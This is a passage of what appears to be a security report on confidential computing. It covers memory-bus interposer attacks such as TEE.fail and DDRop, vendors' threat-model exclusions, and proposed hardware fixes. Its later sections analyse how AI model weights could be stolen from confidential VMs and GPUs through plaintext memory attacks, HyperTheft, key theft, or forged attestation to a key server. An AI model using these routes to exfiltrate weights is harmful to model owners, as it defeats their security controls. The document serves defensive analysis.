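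*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another proposal, TLSLatch, which also uses the handshake but puts a different value in the attestation, a hash of the server's temporary public number. The client computes the same hash from its own connection and compares the two. If a relay attacker substitutes another number, the hashes don't match, and an attacker who leaves the number unchanged cannot compute the shared secret without the matching private number. The customer still has to trust the virtual machine's operating-system kernel and TLS software not to leak that private number.

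Better binding helps only against relays. An attacker with a stolen PCK can put whatever value the client expects into a forged quote.

### Revoking a stolen key

TCB recovery worked reasonably well after Foreshadow and SGAxe because Intel could first close the leak with microcode. The PCK on Intel's processors depends on the version of the trusted components, so an update also produces a new key. Customers can then refuse attestations that rely on the old one.

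Updating the processor does not stop an attacker with a bus interposer. The processor attacked in TEE.fail was fully updated, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. After an update, the attacker can extract the new PCK with the same equipment. On AMD's Milan processors, the attacker does not have to repeat the attack, because the root seed yields the keys for all versions.

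A vendor can also revoke an individual processor's certificate, but only after someone discovers that the key was stolen. An attacker who buys a server and extracts its key at home leaves no trace on anyone else's machine, and the processor keeps working normally. The forged quotes contain nothing unusual. A customer who saw the same processor identifier from two distant places at once might become suspicious, but a careful attacker would presumably avoid that.

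Revocation takes time even after someone discovers a compromise. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the finder has to report the compromise to the vendor, who may then need a while to publish the revocation. Revocation also can't recover secrets that customers have already sent. For example, an attacker who has Secret's master key still has it after the vendor revokes the processor's certificate.

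### Accepting only known processors

A customer can avoid the problem of unknown thefts by accepting only processors on a list. A PCK from a second-hand server is then useless, because its certificate names a processor that is not on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing processors known to be in physically secure places, and report that several blockchain services are introducing such lists or checks of the machine's location.

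TEE Anchor, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese company Acompany, turns the list into certificates. An organization reads the unique identifier of each of its processors from a genuine attestation or vendor certificate, and signs a certificate that the processor belongs to it. A customer does the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the organization's certificate. This works for SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and added about 5 milliseconds to verification in tests on SGX and TDX. The organization can also revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

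The customer now has to trust the organization's physical security and record-keeping. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organization's machines, including through poor management or tampering before delivery. A processor's identifier does not show whether someone copied its key earlier. If an attacker extracts the PCK of a server on its way to the data centre, they can later sign quotes from anywhere, and the quotes will carry an approved identifier. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's SGX keys on arrival. The organization must also revoke the certificates of machines it sells, since the new owner has unlimited time to open them.

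Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates relays on attested TLS, because the attacker would need a physical attack to steal the server's private key. This argument assumes that the attestation is already bound to the server's certificate or key. If the attestation contains only a random number, the attacker can relay a report from a listed machine without stealing anything, and the identifier will match. Sakurai also leaves aside keys that leak through software bugs.

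Intel and AMD have similar schemes. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a machine's owner signs a statement about the machine's identifier. Intel ships this scheme with its attestation software, but it covers only SGX and TDX. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces the VCEK with a signing key that AMD derives for a particular cloud provider, so the certificate shows which provider requested it. Sakurai interprets AMD's documentation to mean that only cloud providers can use VLEK.

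### Proving that a machine is in a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, a check that uses a second chip. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software the machine started and signs the record with its own key. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centers. The customer requests attestations from both the trust domain and the TPM, then checks that the two attestations describe the same software and refer to each other.

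This design is meant to stop an attacker who runs the trust domain at home and forwards all TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. A careless attacker's two records would not match. The version for customers who rent a whole server also puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into the TDX attestation, to stop a careful attacker from copying the right values. The version for ordinary cloud customers uses a virtual TPM, which the provider runs in software, so it depends more on the provider's honesty. The design does not yet work on SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record what a virtual machine loads after launch.

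The customer has to trust the provider to issue correct certificates and not to attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues consider the second assumption economically reasonable, because a provider caught attacking its own hardware would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. They also assume that attackers cannot forge hardware signatures. With a stolen PCK, however, an attacker could presumably rent an honest server for its TPM record and forge a TDX quote to match. To detect this, the customer would also have to check the processor's identifier.

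The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, instead keeps a shared registry of processors and their verified locations. According to Sakurai, the evidence includes visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags. Adding a processor requires a majority vote, so no single company can approve a machine in somebody's basement. But registration is slow and expensive, and a visit shows only where a processor was on that day.

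| Defence | Whom the customer newly has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TCB recovery and revocation | Nobody new | Nobody knows about the theft, or the leak has no patch |
| TEE Anchor and Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Someone extracts a key before delivery, on site or after resale |
| AMD's VLEK | The cloud provider | An insider attacks the provider's machines |
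| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider and the TPM | A stolen PCK forges the TDX half |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members and their inspectors | Someone moves or opens a machine after the inspection |

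## Physical access, vendors' exclusions and hardware repairs

Approved-processor lists and inspections help only if someone keeps attackers away from the machines. Intel and AMD leave this to the building's owner, and have said so in response to every interposer attack since 2025.

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On 28 October 2025, Intel replied to Chuang and colleagues that TEE.fail did not change this position. The same day, AMD said in its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".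 TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* quotes a similar AMD statement from September 2026 about a newer attack on DDR5 servers, evidently DDRop.

These replies assume that encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory modules and sees their contents once, while the data centre's locks and guards protect against anyone trying to attach something to a running server. Intel therefore advises customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it, and suggests that owners identify their machines during attestation. Asad and colleagues also expect the company that hosts the hardware to provide the physical defence, which they call "substantially more expensive" than the kind a TEE offers.

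There is a good case for dividing the work this way. A remote attacker can target the hypervisors of many servers at once, but installing an interposer requires physical access to each server. A TEE that stops remote attacks is therefore useful even if it can't stop physical ones. Stronger encryption would also reduce the memory and speed available to every customer, including those who worry only about remote attacks.

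### The researchers' reply

Researchers object that the company with access to the hardware is usually the one the customer does not want to trust. KU Leuven describes SGX and SEV as ways to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". Schneier concedes that the attacks need physical access but calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a DDRop attacker needs only brief, one-time physical access to the server beyond the capabilities already assumed in TEE threat models. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could get this, as could someone who handles the server in transit or an authority that compels the operator.

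In June 2026, Asad and colleagues sided with the vendors, arguing that BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. Their logic is sound, because a successful attack of a kind the vendors excluded does not show that their security claims were wrong. But customers who need protection against physical attacks still cannot rely on those claims.

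The boundary is also hard to apply to an interposer. Asad and colleagues say that a customer does not have to trust data-centre technicians who can touch switched-off hardware, but does have to trust the host not to attack the running machine. A technician could install an interposer while the server is off, and the host's software could use it after the server starts.

AMD released fixes for BadRAM and for a physical attack on the Secure Processor, so it does not treat every physical attack as out of scope. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends memory modules with a locked SPD chip. Shen and Qin describe AMD's mitigations for memory attacks as selective. They say AMD mitigates these attacks because they generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection does, and sometimes need only software. AMD may also simply have fixed what it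 could in firmware.

### Facts and advertising

The researchers and the two companies agree on most of the facts, and neither company denies that the interposers work. The main open factual question is how likely an attacker is to reach a server in a well-run data centre and stay unnoticed. The researchers couldn't test this because they worked on machines they controlled.

Most of the dispute is about what the vendors and their customers tell the public. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticizes Intel, AMD and Nvidia for not displaying these exclusions prominently. All three also promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is one of the main dangers. The article reports that more than a dozen other organizations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about their TEEs. Moore, a security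 specialist with over 30 years of experience, says in the article that he was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

Intel's advertising has not become more cautious since then. Intel promises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads with TDX and a related technology, TDX Connect, in its 2026 Platform Security Report (Intel, 2026). A buyer such as a hospital would probably not realize from this phrase that the protection stops at the memory slots.

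The vendors' technical documents do set out the limits, but the critics are right that vendors claim more protection in their sales material. Vendors could settle this part of the dispute without new hardware by saying, for example, that a TEE protects against the cloud's software and against staff who can't touch the server. Customers could then decide whether that is enough. Some companies already add their own protections to what the chipmakers supply, and the same journalist gives Meta as an example.

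### What the equipment costs

Intel and AMD can more easily justify the exclusion if the attacks are expensive. The published prices have fallen a long way since 2019:

| Attack | Published | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | 2019 | $170,000 | One commercial bus analyzer |
| BadRAM | 2024 | About $10 | A microcontroller, a socket and a battery |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Less than €50 | An interposer |
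| WireTap | 2025 | Less than $1,000 | An interposer built from second-hand electronics |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Less than $1,000 | An interposer built with simple tools |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 | Parts for one interposer system, in a batch of ten |

Membuster's analyzer cost about a thousand times as much as DDRop's parts, but it had to record everything that crossed a fast bus. DDRop only has to disturb a few writes at the right moment, so it needs no recording equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail are closer to Membuster because they also record the bus. They were cheap because the researchers slowed the memory until old equipment could keep up.

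The figures do not include the skill needed to design the attack. DDRop had nine authors, from three universities and Google, and the $159 excludes their work and the assembly of the boards. A second attacker would need less skill because, according to The Hacker News, the team is publishing its board designs, firmware and attack code.

They also leave out control of the host, which all the attacks in the table require in some form. A cloud operator already has this control, but for an outsider, getting it may be much harder than buying the parts.

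The last omission is the time an attacker needs at the machine. DDRop's compact board takes minutes to install. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment, which a co-worker in a shared server room might well notice. Battering RAM's small board had already avoided this problem on DDR4, and DDRop avoids it on current servers.

### Randomised encryption

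Encrypting each memory write with a new counter or random value, as client SGX did, would stop WireTap and TEE.fail, as well as software attacks such as CipherLeaks and Heracles. Sakurai notes that this change requires new hardware inside the processor.

The processor has to store the changing values. In client SGX, each 64-byte line of counters covered eight lines of data. The same layout would use 64 GB for counters on a server with 512 GB of protected memory. The processor also has to fetch the right counter before it can decrypt a line, and update that counter each time it writes the line.

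Software can get part of the benefit on existing machines by padding secrets with counters, as AMD advised developers to do in 2022. The padded data take up twice the space, which is acceptable for a few cryptographic keys but not for everything in a large virtual machine.

Neither version protects against an attacker who can restore old memory, since the attacker can restore the counter together with the ciphertext. Counters therefore need their own protection. Without it, client SGX's kind of encryption would also create a new leak. It XORs the data with a string of bits computed from the key, address and counter. Suppose the string for counter value 8 is 0110. The data 0101 then become 0011. If an attacker rolls the counter back so that the processor uses the value 8 again, the new data 1100 become 1010. The XOR of the two ciphertexts is 1001, which is also the XOR of the two pieces of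 data, so anyone who knows the first piece can work out the second.

### Authentication codes

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode already tags memory with the authentication codes described earlier. Intel recommends this mode as additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM, presumably because data that the attacker reads through the wrong address no longer match their code.

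Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Battering RAM attacked a third-generation Xeon, so the owner of such a machine would have to buy a newer one to follow Intel's recommendation.

TDX's tags take up little space, since each 28-bit tag is about 5% of the size of the 64-byte line it protects. But they stop only one of DDRop's two attacks on TDX and do not stop TEE.fail.

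### Freshness trees at server scale

Of the cryptographic repairs, only client SGX's combination of changing counters and a tree stops both passive and active interposers.

On a server with 512 GB of protected memory, the tags and the tree would need about 128 GB more. The tree's four extra levels could also add four memory accesses to a single read. The slowdown would depend on how often the processor already has the necessary counters in its cache, so a program that reads scattered parts of a large dataset would slow down most.

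A smaller tree, covering only page tables and control structures, might be a reasonable compromise. DDRop took control of TDX through these structures, which are tiny compared with customers' data. At eight bytes per 4 KB page, the page-table entries for 512 GB of memory take up about 1 GB. The smaller tree would presumably stop both of DDRop's published attacks on TDX. An attacker could still roll back a customer's account balance, or read repeated ciphertexts with a passive interposer.

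Intel and AMD did not mention a tree of either size in their replies to the interposer attacks. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes, since Intel discontinued client SGX partly because of its performance. Proving who manages a machine adds much less overhead than encryption with a tree, because the customer checks the proof only during attestation, while the tree affects every memory access. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds for his own scheme and cites about 550 milliseconds for one that queries a physical TPM.

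### Memory inside the package

A manufacturer could also put the memory chips inside the processor's package, leaving no slot for an interposer. An attacker would then have to open the package to reach the wires. This would stop all the interposers described here, including passive ones, and would also stop BadRAM if no removable module remains.

AMD has announced such a design for its Versal Premium Gen 2 chips, which are used in products such as radar and telecommunications equipment. At Hot Chips 2026, a conference for chip designers, AMD claimed that the design takes up about 60% less area than a conventional layout, according to ServeTheHome. The company also argued that putting memory in the package reduces the attack surface, and it still encrypts the memory's contents. HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X* reports that partners will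 get samples at the end of 2026.

Servers use far more memory than these chips contain. An operator who buys a processor with built-in memory can't add more later, and has to replace the whole package when a memory chip fails. Soldering the memory to the motherboard would be less drastic, but readers of Schneier's post objected that an attacker could still clip a device onto the chips' pins, and that today's attestations give customers no reasonable way to check that the memory is soldered.

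### Detecting an interposer at startup

Startup checks are the cheapest repair, and Intel and AMD already use them against BadRAM. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's attestation reports now show whether the machine completed its check, so a customer can refuse a machine that skipped it. Arm's specification for CCA, its cloud TEE, appears to require a similar check, but *Rogue Memory* leaves the check untested for lack of hardware.

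Battering RAM evades these checks because its interposer stays inactive until the machine has started. Firmware could look for other signs of an interposer, such as unusually slow memory. A speed check would detect the equipment used in WireTap and TEE.fail, at least until the attacker bought a faster analyzer, but it would miss DDRop, which runs at full speed. A startup test of the wire that reports memory errors would probably miss DDRop too, because the attacker could leave the wire connected until the test was over.

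### Tamper-responsive enclosures

Banks and certificate authorities keep important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that can erase their secrets when someone tries to open them. A server in a similar enclosure could detect the physical access needed to install any interposer. The enclosure might also stop attacks on the processor's voltage lines, such as VoltPillager. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) advises high-risk customers using some of the company's older chips to consider tamper-responsive enclosures or potting (embedding the electronics in resin).

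Sealed servers would be awkward to run. Technicians have to replace failed memory modules and fans, and each repair would set off the sensors or require a trusted procedure for switching them off. The enclosure would also have to let out a lot of heat without leaving openings that tools could fit through.

A dishonest operator can install the interposer before any customer sends data, so erasing secrets is not enough. The enclosure would also have to destroy the machine's attestation key, so that an opened server could never again pass a customer's check. The sensors would need power while the server is off, or the operator could unplug the server before opening it. The customer would also need evidence that the enclosure exists and that somebody other than the operator installed it.

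The response also has to be fast. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attacker suddenly lowering a chip's voltage to a level where its circuits stop working but its memory keeps its contents. On the chip the researchers tested, the voltage monitor was too slow to trigger the erasure, so the attacker had unlimited time to extract the data.

### AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips

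In November 2026, AMD announced three chips that put some of this protection inside the package. They are new "TR" versions in the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2. Versal chips combine ordinary processor cores with an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), whose circuits the customer can configure after buying the chip. AMD hopes to sell the TR versions to makers of defence systems, network equipment, financial technology and industrial controls.

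Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves the bare silicon back of the chip on top. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who removes the lid and thins the silicon can watch the transistors switch, or cause faults with a laser. According to TechRadar, AMD protects the chip by bonding a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, over the entire back. The chip will not start if someone has tampered with this layer or removed it. AMD also mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces without explaining it, and TechRadar takes this to mean that an attacker could not substitute another shield. The TR chips also have an improved detector for voltage glitches, and a new one for attacks that disturb two supply lines at once.

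AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the design protects only against specified methods of attack. It lists those methods in documentation that its public product page does not link to. Outsiders cannot test the design until samples arrive in the second half of 2027. Similar shields have existed since at least 2017, when the French research institute CEA-Leti presented one. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences are highly effective but expensive and highly customized, so AMD's main contribution may be to offer one as a standard part.

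The shield would not protect a cloud server from DDRop even if AMD put it on an EPYC processor, because the interposer sits in a memory slot and never touches the back of the processor. An FPGA's owner mostly wants to protect a design stored inside the chip, and AMD describes anti-tamper technology for these products in those terms, whereas a server's processor constantly sends customers' data to memory modules in open slots. AMD's packaged memory would help, but it comes with a different Versal family from the one that has the shield.

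The buyers' situations also differ. An army that puts a TR chip in a radar owns the radar and worries that an enemy will capture it, so it has good reason to install the protection properly. In a cloud, the customer distrusts the server's owner.

The glitch detectors would be easier to reuse, because Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues took over EPYC's Secure Processor with a voltage glitch, but AMD has not announced them for its servers. When researchers reported a glitching attack on a Zen 4 desktop processor in 2025, AMD replied that such attacks were outside the threat model. TechRadar concludes that the Versal announcement does not change EPYC's threat model.

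## Which attacks can reach a model's weights

Which attacks can reach a model's weights depends on where the weights are at the time. Cloud processors keep most of their memory in open slots, where an attacker can fit an interposer. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and the GPUs in most AI servers have their memory inside the package rather than in slots.

### From the disk to the GPU

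An AI company that wants to run its model on a cloud provider's servers without trusting the provider can encrypt the weights, store them with the provider and keep the key on a key server elsewhere. When a confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, it sends its attestation to the key server, which releases the key if the attestation passes. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Nvidia published a reference architecture of this kind in March 2026, combining a CVM, a protected GPU and a "key broker".

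After the CVM decrypts the file, TDX or SEV-SNP encrypts the weights again on their way to the memory modules, using the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploited. An interposer can record the ciphertext. On SEV-SNP without Ciphertext Hiding, the hypervisor can also read the ciphertext.

Next, the weights travel to the GPU over PCIe. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so Nvidia's driver inside the CVM encrypts the data and puts them in a "bounce buffer", a piece of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this encryption uses a changing counter, so replayed data fail the check, which gives it the freshness that current server memory lacks. Nvidia's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* also describes direct access with encryption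 built into the link, but Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, tested an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The host could still see some unencrypted headers, and the timing of certain transfers revealed their size. The researchers could not confirm how the weights travel because the Nvidia software that moves them is closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence for the newer B200 GPU. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 calls to a decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB, while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CVM. This is roughly what one would expect if the driver encrypts everything. However, their study measures speed and assumes the system is secure.

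The GPU stores the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips inside its package. The weights appear to be unencrypted there, although Asad and Grunseid write that they stay encrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs them in plaintext, and Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, also describes HBM as unencrypted. A firewall protects the memory instead. According to ACM Queue, a GPU in confidential mode blocks the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from a protected region. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from outside and found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. They asked Nvidia what those 1,042 fields do.

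An attacker would have to open the package to read HBM directly. Gu and colleagues treat this as outside the threat model and expect an attempt to carry a high risk of destroying the chip. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell instead has memory chips outside the package, and it encrypts its traffic with them, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

Models too large for one GPU run on several, often connected by Nvidia's NVLink. Hopper GPUs send data over these links unencrypted for performance reasons. Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts it at nearly full speed, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nvidia supports this for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* claims the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. When a model answers questions,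 the links probably carry mostly intermediate results, so even on Hopper, tapping them would not necessarily reveal the weights.

| Where the weights are | Encryption | Who could observe them | What the observer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The company's own key | The operator, or an intruder in the storage system | Ciphertext |
| CVM memory | Deterministic | Anyone with an interposer, and on some AMD machines the hypervisor | Ciphertext, or plaintext with an attack such as DDRop |
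| PCIe and the bounce buffer | With a changing counter | The host | Ciphertext, sizes and timing |
| HBM in an H100 or B200 | None | Someone who can open the package and keep the chip working | Plaintext |
| NVLink | None on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Someone who can tap the links between GPUs | Plaintext on Hopper, if any weights cross the link |

### A terabyte or 32 bytes

An attacker can copy the weights in bulk, steal the key to the encrypted file, or trick the key server into sending the key to a false CVM. Bulk copying involves far more data. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 Gbit/s, that takes

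8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. A typical file key has 32 bytes, about 31 billion times fewer, and would cross the same connection in about a quarter of a microsecond.

Decrypting the model requires both the key and the encrypted file. The operator already stores the file, so with the key it can decrypt the model on any computer without moving a terabyte out of a protected machine. An outside intruder would still have to copy the file, but from a storage system instead of a TEE.

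### Copying the weights in bulk

TEE.fail recovered signing keys by matching ciphertexts against a short list of public values, but no such list exists for unknown weights. A 16-byte encrypted block holds eight 16-bit weights, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. Even if each weight had only 1,000 likely values, the block would have 10²⁴ combinations. The ciphertext also depends on the address, so the attacker would need a separate list of ciphertexts for each of the 62.5 billion blocks in 1 TB.

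An attacker who suspects that a company is secretly running a public model could test this by having the processor encrypt the public weights at the same addresses and comparing the result with the company's encrypted weights. A match would identify the model but would not reveal any weights that were still secret.

Heracles comes closer to extracting weights on SEV-SNP, because it lets an attacker guess data one byte at a time. If the CVM copied its weights in a way that allowed this, the attacker would need about 128 guesses per byte on average, or 128 trillion for 1 TB. At an assumed rate of a million guesses per second, this would take about four years, so the method is much better suited to stealing passwords and keys.

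Attacks that return plaintext don't have this problem, because they work on any data. DDRop's debug attack copies a trust domain's memory if TDX is in its default mode. On unpatched machines, Fabricked did the same to SEV-SNP with software alone, and the worst of the flaws that Google found in TDX could do so too. If the weights are in the CVM's memory at the time, the attacker gets them as well. The researchers demonstrated access to protected memory but did not extract a large model, so the theft of weights by this route is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

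The weights may be in the CVM's memory only briefly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on the encrypted link to one GPU, so a server could load 1 TB of weights onto eight GPUs in about 13 seconds if its storage were fast enough. The CVM can then erase its own copy. An operator who misses the loading period can restart the machine and wait for the CVM to load the weights again.

A compromised CVM can also expose weights that have already reached the GPU. The CVM holds the keys for the PCIe link and fully controls the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker who read the link keys could presumably decrypt the traffic in the bounce buffer. An attacker who could run code in the CVM could order the GPU to send the weights back, at about the same speed. Gu and colleagues did not carry out either attack, and DDRop and Fabricked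 targeted only CPUs.

Stealing whole models was much easier before Nvidia encrypted the PCIe link to its GPUs. *Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that an attacker could record PCIe traffic and use it to reconstruct whole models that were as accurate as the originals. Encryption now blocks that method on GPUs in confidential mode.

### HyperTheft

An attacker who cannot read the weights can try to infer them from their effect on a computation. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *HyperTheft*, using the ciphertext of neural networks protected by AMD's SEV. A neural network combines its input with its weights and writes intermediate results to memory. The researchers recorded a 1 when two successive writes to the same address produced the same ciphertext, and a 0 when the ciphertext changed.

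This record depends only indirectly on the weights and covers a small part of the computation, so it is not enough to calculate each weight. Yuan and colleagues instead generated different weights that do the same job, using a hyper-network (a neural network that outputs the weights of another network).

1. *Train example models.* The attacker trains about 25 to 30 models on their own data. Each learns to tell two kinds of picture apart, for instance cats and ships. The attacker records the pattern of matching ciphertexts while each model runs.
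2. *Train the hyper-network.* The hyper-network compresses a record into 64 numbers and expands these into weights for a new model. The attacker checks how well the new model does the original task and adjusts the hyper-network until its models work.
3. *Attack the victim.* The attacker records the victim while it processes one input and feeds the record to the hyper-network, which produces a model for the victim's task.

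The attacker only needs to know the general type of input the victim model takes, such as chest X-rays. They do not need to know the model's structure, send it queries or have examples of what it recognizes.

The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights for 17 victim models. On tasks with two possible answers, the generated models were right 77% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% to 98% for the victim models. With ten possible answers, a single small model scored 68% to 73%, and a majority vote among 21 generated models scored 91% to 94%.

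These results show that deterministic encryption leaks information about a model, but the experiments were far from an attack on a frontier model. Most of the victims were small image classifiers. The standard version of VGG, one of the larger designs, has about 138 million weights, so a trillion-parameter model is about 7,000 times as large. For vision transformers, the design most similar to a language model, Yuan and colleagues generated only the attention layers and assumed that the rest was public. They also simulated many of the recordings, because the tool SEV-Step did not yet work with the newest SEV-SNP firmware. The simulation matched SEV-Step on the programs that both could run.

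The attack also produces a substitute model that handles only one narrow task. To imitate a classifier with ten answers, the attacker needs records of at least ten runs and a separate generated model for each answer. Llama 3.2, a language model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, based on all the text before it. The published results give no indication that the method would scale to a language model.

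The models that HyperTheft attacked also ran on the CPU, which wrote intermediate results to encrypted memory that the attacker could watch. A confidential GPU keeps most of these results inside its package, so the attacker sees no ciphertext for them to compare.

### Other ways to infer weights

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers weights from an SGX enclave. After each layer, a neural network passes its results through an activation function, and some versions access different parts of memory depending on the input value. The attacker sends chosen inputs and watches these accesses. This revealed all the weights in the first layer, with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight. Even if the attack could continue through every layer, recovering a trillion weights would take about 20 trillion queries.

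*DNN Latency Sequencing* uses single-stepping on SGX to find out a model's structure, such as the number and types of its layers, but not its weights.

Some designs keep only part of a language model in a TEE and disguise the rest with secret values, so that an unprotected GPU can do most of the computation. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on versions that prepare these secrets once and reuse them to save time. The attack exploits the disguise, so it does not affect a server whose GPU is protected.

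A physical attacker could also measure a chip's power consumption while it uses the weights. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the chip has to compute on unencrypted data. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated such an attack with noise-free measurements. Recovering an AES key took fewer than ten measurements. Getting a working copy of a neural network took 5,000 for one with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million measurements.

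One reason is rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, so an attacker who measures the total cannot tell which number the chip added. The data in deeper layers also vary less, which gives the attacker fewer differences to measure. Qaiss and colleagues had in mind GPUs in devices such as drones and cameras, which an attacker can take home.

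The two groups disagree about how exact a stolen copy has to be. Yuan and colleagues argue that one to five wrong weights out of about 10 million can ruin a model, but that figure comes from attacks that deliberately changed the weights where errors do the most damage. Qaiss and colleagues found that approximate copies often work well and are far easier to obtain. An attacker may therefore not need every digit of every weight. However, even approximate recovery failed for ResNet-18, which is tiny compared with a frontier model.

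### Stealing the key

The key to the weights file is in the CVM's memory while the CVM decrypts the file. Table matching can't read a random key directly, but an attack that returns plaintext can, and it has to read only 32 bytes instead of a terabyte of weights.

An attacker can also target the calculations that use keys, as Plundervolt and TEE.fail did. An attacker who recorded the key server's encrypted reply and later obtained the CVM's private key might be able to decrypt the reply. TEE.fail's method could recover that key if the software uses it with the same kind of table lookups, but TEE.fail demonstrated the method on signatures.

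Researchers have stolen keys from all three kinds of TEE. We infer from this that the same methods would yield the key that decrypts a model's weights. A CVM can make the theft harder by erasing the key as soon as it has loaded the weights, but the operator can restart the machine to force it to request the key again.

### Deceiving the key server

An attacker who can forge an attestation quote can get the key to a model's encrypted weights without attacking the machine that runs the model. The attacker needs the encrypted file, the measurement that the key server expects, and an attestation key that the key server accepts, such as a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) extracted from a server at home. If the key server accepts the forged quote, it sends the file key, and the attacker can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

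An attacker can also use DDRop on TDX, or Fabricked on unpatched SEV-SNP machines, to forge the measurement of a backdoored program, which can then receive the key and pass it on.

The GPU's attestation does little to prevent this. In the design that Gu and colleagues studied, a program inside the CVM checks the GPU's report, and the user then activates the GPU. This protects a genuine CVM from a fake GPU, but a fake CVM can skip the check. The key server could also require the GPU's report, but Chuang and colleagues satisfied such a requirement with a report from another computer.

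They also demonstrated most of the other steps with their stolen PCK, but they did not request the key to a frontier model, so the last step is again an inference. Whether such a request would succeed depends on the key server's rules, such as whether the server accepts only listed processors.

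## Can an enclave hold weights against a state?

A key server's rules must withstand anyone trying to steal the weights, which for a frontier model may include foreign intelligence services. The usual standard for defending against them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one.

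### RAND's security levels

RAND divides attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the resources behind them. Each category has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to withstand such attacks.

| Category | Typical attacks | Matching level | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | SL1 | None required |
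| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | None required |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | 8 |

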